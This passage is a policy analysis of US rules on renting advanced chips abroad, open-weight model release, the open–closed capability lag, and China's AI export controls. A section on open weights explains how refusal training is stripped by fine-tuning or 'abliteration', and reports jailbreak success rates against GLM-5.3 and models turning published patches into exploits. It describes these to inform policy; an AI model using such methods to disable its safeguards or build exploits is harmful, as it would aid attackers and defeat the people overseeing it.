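| A model like DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
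| A model at the old weights threshold | 10^26 | About 10.5 years |

A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve these times. At the pace of improvement assumed earlier for the weights threshold, a developer starting the last job two years from now would need only 14 months, even with 16-bit numbers.

The threshold also leaves room to run a model for many users. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter in use, or 10^11 operations for a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time. If the chips reach only 10% of their peak rate because they are waiting for data from memory, they can produce about 750,000 tokens a second. That would support 15,000 simultaneous sessions at 50 tokens a second each, which a hacking group could use to run an open-weight model as a set of automated agents.

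The rule therefore seriously hinders frontier training on rented chips, but does little to stop distillation, fine-tuning or moderate use of a finished model. A Chinese company can also rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. This would help little with a single training run, because the data centres would have to exchange data constantly, and once linked they would count as one. But it would work for running a model, because ten unconnected data centres can each serve a tenth of the users without exchanging any data.

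### Smuggling and the five-country licences

Controls on rented chips also give companies a reason to obtain the chips illegally. In December 2025, on the day Trump said he would allow H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s to China and other destinations. At $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips, about seven times as many as it would take to exceed the threshold in the November rule.

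The November rule responds to smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. For the first five countries, the licence requirement depends on the destination, so the Johor data centre's supplier now needs a licence even if the centre has no Chinese customers.

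An American cloud company in Johor doesn't need this licence, as long as its supplier sends BIS a monthly report of the chips' type, quantity and destination. The exemption gives American companies an advantage over local rivals, although section 744.24 applies to both. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may use import restrictions or Entity List designations to respond to countries that tolerate evasion.

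The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to design their own chips and have them made abroad. Foundries have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the data-centre category. If a chip is in that category and BIS has not approved or authorised its designer, the foundry needs a licence to ship it. Holland & Knight writes that even designers in Israel can't qualify as "authorised", so those without separate approval face immediate disruption.

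Checking who is using a chip is harder than checking where it is. With its server and cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 758 of them need about one megawatt. In 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A rental that exceeds the new threshold could therefore use only a small part of an ordinary data centre, and an inspector would learn little from the electricity bill. BIS has to rely on customer records, which a front company with an untraceable owner can falsify.

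Congress has considered the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. The American chip industry's trade association, SIA (2026), opposes such mandates as untested and potentially infeasible, and says they could undermine trust in American chips. Location checks would help BIS find a server moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but they would not help with rentals, because the chip stays at its declared location while the customer uses it remotely.

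### Regulating a service through a chip

In a 2009 opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated rented computing capacity as a service outside the Export Administration Regulations, but under the November rule a data centre may need a licence to provide it. The law firm WilmerHale questions whether BIS had the authority to issue all of the rule. It notes that the agency had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law.

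BIS can reply that it is regulating the chips. Congress expressly gave it power over in-country transfers. If the Johor company bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to customers in Shenzhen, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer. The argument is strongest for new sales, where the supplier is exporting a listed item and knows what the buyer will do with it.

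The legal basis for the rule is weaker for data centres that already served Chinese customers and continue to do so, because nobody exports anything and the use of the chips does not change. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences would lift. BIS may have avoided this difficulty by threatening future restrictions instead of declaring the existing service illegal. A data centre that expects to buy more American chips would probably take the threat seriously.

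Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips abroad "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now also says that this requirement always covered cases where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves.

BIS's earlier statements contradict this. *Throwing Away The Toaster*, published on Mondaq, reports that when BIS revised its chip controls in October 2023, it wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing power and was still evaluating how to respond. It would have had no reason to write that if it had just banned the practice. In May 2025, BIS described training models for Chinese companies on rented chips as a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence use, which is much narrower than a general ban. A company that relied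 on these statements has a good defence, but would have to pay lawyers to make it.

BIS does not appear to have wanted the rule in this form. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government. The situation is awkward because BIS officials will have to interpret and defend the rule.

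### Whether the rule is worth its cost

According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the government is concerned that advanced computing could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances. A company can use a chip for these purposes whether it owns or rents it, so any good reasons for keeping a chip out of Shenzhen largely apply to stopping a Shenzhen company from renting thousands of them across the border.

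Among the newest chips, the B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and the B300 about 54,000. Both are well above the January rule's limit of 21,000, so BIS still presumes it will refuse to let them into China. Without the November rule, a Chinese laboratory could have avoided this limit by renting them in Malaysia.

The case for refusing rentals is weaker for H200s. The government has already agreed to consider selling these chips to China, so it would gain little by refusing to let Chinese companies rent them abroad. It has more control over rentals, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a customer in a minute, whereas a chip sold to China can't be recalled. BIS reviews section 744.24 applications case by case, so it could approve H200 rentals and refuse those for newer chips.

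The threshold affects fairly small contracts. At an assumed $2.50 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $17 million a year to rent. A data centre may have to separate its Chinese customers from the rest, trace their owners and give its supplier normally confidential records. Some operators will decide that Chinese customers are not worth the trouble, which is presumably part of the purpose. Others may buy Chinese chips to serve them, and American suppliers would then lose the sale and information about the customer. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

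### Renting chips and using a finished model

A company that rents chips decides what to run on them. It can train its own model and download the weights, or run an open or stolen model without any provider's safeguards. A customer who only has access to a provider's finished model can do neither, and the provider can refuse the customer's requests.

Section 744.24 is mainly about renting, but it also covers intermediaries because it counts computing power provided "to or for" D:5 companies. For example, it could apply to a Singapore company with no Chinese owners that rents 1,000 H100s in Johor to train a model for a carmaker in Shenzhen. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that the rule requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train or supply models for D:5 companies. WilmerHale also reads it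 this way, so both firms take the rule to cover models supplied to these companies if the computing power behind them is above the threshold and outside the United States.

This could affect ordinary chatbots. If the Singapore company ran a public model on 20,000 H100s and Chinese companies accounted for 3% of its use, their share would equal 600 chips, which is below the threshold. At 5%, it would equal 1,000, which is above it. But if BIS counted every chip that these customers' prompts could reach, the company would need a licence in both cases. It would also need to find out which of its users worked for Chinese-owned companies, a problem much like the one Anthropic faced in June.

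The rule doesn't cover a model that runs in Oregon, whoever uses it, because nobody has exported the chips. If the developer moved the same service to Dublin, its Chinese customers' use could count towards the threshold. An American developer would therefore have a reason to serve Chinese companies from the United States, where only a letter like the one Anthropic received could stop it.

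## Open-weight models and how long a lead lasts

A company in Shenzhen that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account with the developer, and no American rule requires a licence for the download. This weakens every control on closed models, because a customer who loses access to a closed model can download the best open one instead. How much a control achieves therefore depends on how far the best open model is behind the closed one.

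### Why published weights need no licence

Openly released weights fall under the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. If an American developer released its weights the same way, BIS would lose authority over them as soon as they were available. Even a company on the Entity List could then download them, although Americans still could not help a foreign missile programme use them.

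The exclusion depends on whether recipients may redistribute the weights, so a developer that sends them to 200 approved laboratories and forbids sharing has not published them. It is less clear whether weights count as published if the licence lets anyone pass them on but bans certain uses.

Before a developer uploads a model's weights, BIS could in principle send it a letter requiring a licence to release them. The developer could object on free-speech grounds, as Bernstein did over encryption code. To control weights after release, BIS would have to write an exception like the one it made for encryption software. That exception would bind American developers but would be very hard to enforce against Zhipu, which publishes its models from China.

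### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs its own model can monitor conversations, block requests with classifiers, ban users and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights ends these options permanently, because people can copy them and run the model on private systems. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

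The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Someone who has the weights can undo this by training the model further on examples of complying with such requests. A quicker method, called abliteration, compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the pattern associated with refusing, and edits the weights to suppress it.

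Often an attacker does not need to do either. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit without stating a malicious purpose. Staff at Anthropic tested the next version. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past that model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so independent replication would be useful. Even a perfect score on such a test would be little evidence that the safeguards could stop an attacker who edits the weights.

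### The case for leaving open release alone

Open weights help researchers who need to examine or change a model's internals, including some of AISI's safety researchers. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient data to anyone, and the provider cannot alter or discontinue the hospital's copy. Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated corporate network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are both open.

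Defenders also use open-weight models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Truth on the Market's *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* similarly argues for spreading open-source defensive tools and focusing regulation on where people use and abuse models.

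Some supporters are more concerned about influence abroad. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warns that America's strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate them at home. If American developers stop publishing good models, foreign companies and governments that want their own weights will build on Chinese ones.

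### The case for a limit

Most people who want restrictions would apply them only to models with dangerous abilities. The Next Web quotes Papadatos, who calls Delangue's argument overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. This objection is strongest for cyberattacks on old equipment, because a good defensive model doesn't help an organisation that has nobody to install the fixes.

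The best open models come from China. An American limit on publishing models would therefore reduce what attackers can do only if it stopped an American developer from publishing something better than attackers could already download. This suggests setting the limit relative to the best existing open model, as BIS did when it exempted weaker closed models from ECCN 4E091. American developers could then publish a model as good as Kimi K3, but would need a review before publishing one much better at writing exploits. The limit would rise as Chinese developers released better models, so it would delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it.

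An article in Just Security proposes standards for testing all models, American or foreign, open or closed, for problems such as jailbreaks and hidden backdoors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could write these standards but could not make them binding. Buyers might still insist that models meet them, but an attacker would have no reason to.

The Trump administration has favoured open release. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models could become global standards and let developers decide whether to release their models openly. As Zhou noted, the administration had also not banned Chinese open models by October 2026. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary cyber review does not so far cover open models. This gap is odd because a review before release is most useful for a model that nobody can withdraw afterwards.

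### Measuring the lag

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models in months. They find the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and count the time between the two releases.

CAISI treats models like students who take the same exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

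CAISI fitted these numbers to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solved half the tasks at a given difficulty, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of them. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

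AISI tested only cyber capabilities. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks and ten attempts at The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated company. It did not use special configurations to maximise the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The narrow tasks are weighted towards easier work, with only eight at expert level.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one general index, found that the best open models had lagged by an average of four months, or about 8 points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a similar index to cyber skills alone and found a longer lag for GLM-5.3.

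| Open model | Test | Closed model or period it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
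| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Best open models since January 2026 | Epoch AI, general index | Average over the period | 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Barry, cyber index | Closed frontier 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

The two government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, but no lag in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, reaching step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. It was also tested on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never produced an exploit that could run arbitrary code, the most dangerous step, whereas the best American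 models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was the leading Chinese model and scored 47 on that index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so earlier scores are not directly comparable.

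### Why the figures differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro looked about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which would put it only two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers had never seen. On one private test, which required models to rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and beat Opus 4.6, but most of the leading models were close to full marks, so the test could reveal little difference between them.

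DeepSeek conceded in its technical paper that it lags by about three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. It also noted that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosting companies, and a badly configured copy scores worse. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 itself.

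The gap between open and closed models tends to be larger on long tasks than on short ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, suggests that open models sometimes lack the ability to generalise that distinguishes closed ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled, but AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep working through a long plan. An open model can even come out ahead on a very narrow test. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes one in which GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting a single type of web flaw, against 32–37% for Claude Code.

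A lag in months is also a poor measure of the distance to the current frontier. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But Fable 5 already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag doesn't show how long an open model would take to reach that score. The lag also grows between open releases. If GLM-5.2 was four months behind in June, somebody still using it in August was six months behind.

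The cyber results are more relevant than the general ones for judging how much time a control on cyber capabilities gains. They range from four to seven months, and the most recent is at the upper end.

### What six months are worth

Suppose a new closed model can find flaws that older models miss, and attackers cannot get an equally capable model for six months. Suppose too that defenders get the closed model on the first day and need nine months to repair everything it reveals. For the last three months of the repair period, attackers can find the flaws that remain. If *L* is the lead and *R* the repair time, the exposed share of the repair period is

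1 − *L*/*R* = 1 − 6/9 = 1/3.

This understates how useful the lead is, because defenders repair flaws throughout it. If they start with 900 flaws and repair 100 a month, only 300 are left when attackers catch up after six months. Exposure can be measured in flaw-months, with one flaw open to attackers for one month counting as one. A six-month lead reduces the total from 900 × 9 ÷ 2 = 4,050 flaw-months to 300 × 3 ÷ 2 = 450, or one ninth as many.

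| Lead | Exposed share of a nine-month repair period | Flaw-months open to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4,050 |
| 4 months | 56% | 1,250 |
| 6 months | 33% | 450 |
| 8 months | 11% | 50 |

Each extra month of lead therefore helps, but the first few help most. The calculation assumes steady repairs, but some organisations never install a fix, and a lead only postpones attacks on them. It also assumes that every defender has the new model from the start. A water company that gets access three months late loses three months of the lead.

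The first model of this kind may have held its lead for about four months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3, released in August, as having similarly strong abilities to build complete exploits, though they do not show that the two models are equal. In the meantime, Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though finding a vulnerability is only the first step in fixing it.

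Publishing a security fix can create a new danger, because anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this by giving GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. With about $1,000 of computing power, the model produced attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords from someone who merely opened a web page. It succeeded against six recent Firefox releases.

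Once attackers have such a model, a software company has to deliver fixes almost as soon as it publishes them. Faster repairs can substitute for a longer lead. If defenders could finish in six months instead of nine, a six-month lead would be long enough without new restrictions on Chinese companies.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes about people in Washington who wanted a larger lead over China before slowing American development. She asked them how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. The calculation also gives a rough answer for software flaws, which is that the lead is long enough if it lasts as long as the repairs. Nobody has an equally simple measure for military power or economic growth, so it is easy to keep asking for a larger lead.

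### Do controls slow rivals or create them?

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial is self-defeating because three years of chip restrictions opened no durable gap and pushed China to build a cheaper, open alternative. Supporters of controls reply that Chinese laboratories would be further ahead without them. The measured lags cannot settle this, because nobody can observe what Moonshot or DeepSeek would have built with unlimited chips. Whether the gap has narrowed also depends on the test. AISI measured a smaller cyber lag in mid-2026 than in 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and CFR saw no evidence in V4 Pro that Chinese companies were catching up.

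Dates make it easier to separate the effects of chip controls from those of model controls. The United States has restricted chips since October 2022. It never enforced its export-control entry for model weights, and it first restricted foreign access to a model in June 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was already out and GLM-5.2 was days from release. Export controls on models therefore explain almost none of the lags that CAISI and AISI measured. Those lags reflect chips, money, skill and the developers' own decisions to keep their weights private.

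Epoch AI's data suggest that Chinese laboratories work with much less computing power and partly make up for it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many, to train GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored almost as well, 148 to 150. Better methods and perhaps distillation explain the small gap in scores. The comparison does not prove that export controls caused the difference in computing power, since Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative and companies also use less computing power to save money.

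More direct evidence appeared in November. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that tighter rules on rentals left data centres in the region with spare capacity. It adds that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. This is consistent with chip controls slowing rivals. But American developers had strengthened their defences against distillation only weeks before, so any increase in the lag could come from either measure or from faster American progress.

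Chip controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek, for example, is moving its software to Huawei's. For now, this means using much weaker chips: according to specifications in Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's newest chip has roughly 17 to 25 times the low-precision computing power of Huawei's next one. But some customers may not return to Nvidia even if Washington relaxes the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that Beijing discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington allowed some sales, to steer demand towards Chinese chips.

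The evidence on models is mostly about use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. The National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the base for about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, and that national AI projects in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates build on it. These figures show that customers will switch, but not that export controls caused the switch, because Chinese models are also much cheaper and OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare prices.

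Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release of GLM-5.2 as a response to the June order against Anthropic. CAISI dates the release to 16 June, four days after the order. Zhipu could have changed its marketing in four days, but it must have started training the model months earlier. The order gave Chinese developers a good sales argument, but it did not cause their progress.

On this evidence, chip controls probably slow Chinese developers but also help China's chip industry grow. The case for controlling access to models is weaker because substitutes are already available. A bank in Jakarta that loses access to a closed American model can download an open Chinese model the same day, whereas a laboratory in Beijing that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may wait years for an equivalent from Huawei. Access controls can still keep a new hacking ability from attackers for a few months if no open model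 has it yet.

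## China's controls on its own AI technology

A company that replaces an American model with a Chinese one depends on Chinese export law instead of American export law. China has restricted exports of some AI technology since 2020. In 2026, China made Meta give up an AI start-up that Meta had already bought. China also proposed that year to require licences for the weights of its largest models.

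### Three legal instruments

The Export Control Law took effect in December 2020 and covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. Parts of it resemble the EAR. It applies when a controlled item leaves the country and also when a Chinese citizen or company provides one to a foreigner. Officials can put an item under temporary control for up to two years. The Commerce Ministry can also block exports to specific foreign organisations. On 22 June 2026 it barred exports of dual-use items to ten American entities, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). In October 2025 the ministry announced controls, much like the American foreign direct product rule, on goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths or Chinese rare-earth technology. Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths* describes this as China's first practical use of its extraterritorial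 powers over dual-use items.

The most important rules for AI are in a separate list, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain under China's foreign trade law. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, explains that nobody may export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited part, while exporting those in the restricted part requires permission.

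The third instrument is the security review of foreign investment. It lets the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, block or reverse a foreign company's purchase of a Chinese one.

### TikTok's algorithm

In summer 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the app's American business. On 28 August China's Commerce Ministry revised its export control catalogue for the first time since 2008, according to Baker McKenzie's *China Amends Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*. Steptoe's *China Updates Its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted from Export* lists five AI technologies among the additions: speech synthesis, voice recognition, automated marking of exam answers, AI user interfaces, and personalised recommendations based on data analysis.

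The last entry describes what TikTok's feed does. The next day, according to Gulf News, Xinhua published an interview with Cui Fan, a trade expert, who said ByteDance should apply for a licence if it planned to export such technology. Beijing could now keep the most valuable part of the app out of the sale, though it had not forbidden the sale itself.

In January 2026 ByteDance moved TikTok's American business into a joint venture with Oracle and other investors, keeping a stake of just under 20%. The venture retrains the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. A Chinese official had said in September 2025 that the deal would include a licence to use the algorithm. Chinese rules treat such a licence as a technology export even if the owner keeps the intellectual property, so the 2020 entry gave Beijing a say in the deal.

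### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research by itself. A Chinese start-up called Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that summer. Meta announced in December that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion.

Several Chinese agencies began reviewing Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus in January 2026. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to cancel the transaction, which had already closed (The Decoder, *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). Meta replied that the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026), but by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, *Meta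 unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026).

On 11 August Manus announced its return to independence. ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus planned to delete the data that certain users had generated since the acquisition on 29 December, and that it gave them until 23 August to copy it.

The NDRC's claim to authority over a Singapore company seems to rest on where the technology was developed. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Chinese law treats intellectual property developed in China as a domestic asset wherever the holding company is registered. It also reports that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the deal, whereas The Decoder reports that the core team had moved to Singapore. If the technology's origin is enough,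 China has jurisdiction on either account, and a start-up can't escape it by moving its staff.

The April order is a published decision, but the following measures are known from press reports. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, says the authorities stopped two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China in March. Press reports in 2025, also based on unnamed sources, said officials had advised other AI researchers and founders not to travel to the United States. IBTimes UK relays a report that American investors now need government approval to invest in Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance.

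An exit ban is a crude but effective way to control the spread of knowledge about training models. It may also lead some founders to start their companies outside China. Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, told CNBC that after the Manus case founders will know that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

### The October 2026 proposal

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Public consultation ended on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal.

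According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the prohibited technologies include AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and high-performance agents used in such systems. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted if it meets specified benchmarks. The ministries are thus trying to distinguish AI weapons from AI products, although one general-purpose model may be both.

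A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

| Test | Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 operations | None released by 20 October; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and one other Qwen model |
| Ranking | World top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

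The estimates for compute and size come from Epoch AI, by way of ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The compute threshold is the same as in ECCN 4E091, which BIS removed a month later. On its own it would have little effect in China, because Chinese developers are short of chips and build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters might use 95 billion of them at a time. By the formula given earlier, it would have to train on

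10^26 ÷ (6 × 9.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14 tokens

to reach the compute threshold. That is 175 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Alibaba used for the base models that DeepSeek distilled into. The size test covers such a model immediately, though a developer could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. ChinaTalk notes that the ministries do not name a ranking body and that they accept rankings on measures as different as safety, training efficiency and number of calls. A cheap, mediocre model could therefore qualify because many people use it.

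In the proposal, "core technology" includes source code, architecture, final and intermediate model weights, and methods for faster training. The proposal would therefore cover much of the know-how to which no item listed in American rules clearly applies.

The proposal would also ban exports of any model trained on what China calls "core data", and would require a licence for a model trained on "important data" even if the data stayed in China. The cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say a model is exempt from this test if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer meets several other conditions. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the controls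 as covering only models that meet both the data and size tests, which would exempt a huge model trained only on public text. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the tests as alternatives, which seems the better reading.

### One model through the procedure

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a closed model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. A bank in Singapore wants to run the model on its own servers, so the company has to give the bank the weights.

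The proposed restriction does not yet apply, but the company must already register the transfer under a temporary system the ministries introduced on the day they published the proposal. The company must decide for itself whether the model is on the list, then give the ministry details including the recipient, the end use and the technology's secrecy grade. Registering does not give it a licence. The duty to register also covers transfers that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

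Once the catalogue changes take effect, the company will need permission before it can hold substantive negotiations. Under China's technology export regulations, the two ministries have 30 working days to review an application. If they approve it, they issue a letter of intent, and the company may then negotiate and sign a contract. The Commerce Ministry has another 15 working days to examine the contract, which takes effect on the day the licence is issued. Excluding negotiations, the reviews can therefore take nine weeks, which is a long time for a product that may lose its lead in a few months.

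The company could avoid most of this by choosing another way to serve the bank:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| Lets the bank send prompts to the model in China | Outside the controls |
| Gives the bank the weights | Licence required |
| Runs the model in its own data centre in Singapore | Licence required, but possibly through an automatic procedure |
| Puts a small version on the bank's laptops | Outside the controls, though the ministry has not defined "lightweight" |
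| Publishes the weights for everyone | Automatic procedure for the release; outside the controls afterwards |

The Commerce Ministry's controls apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country, and the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that answering a foreign customer's prompts does not move it. BIS told cloud companies something similar between 2009 and 2014, but Lutnick assumed the opposite in June. The exemption also means the controls don't stop foreign customers from using those answers to distill Chinese models. Chinese developers who publish their weights have little to lose from distillation, but those who now keep them private may come to worry about it as Anthropic does.

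The registration system would also cover a deal like Meta's, because a company has to register if ownership or control of listed technology passes to a foreign entity. ChinaTalk concludes that similar deals will need an export licence in future, even if the start-up has moved abroad. That conclusion probably overstates the change, because the proposal restricts only agents above specified performance thresholds. For deals involving less capable agents, the NDRC would still need its investment review.

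### Will China stop publishing weights?

In the summer of 2026 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, both open and closed. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that two of the sources said the limits might apply only to future models. The Financial Times reported similar talks on 21 July, according to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) found that the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and that officials had not decided anything.

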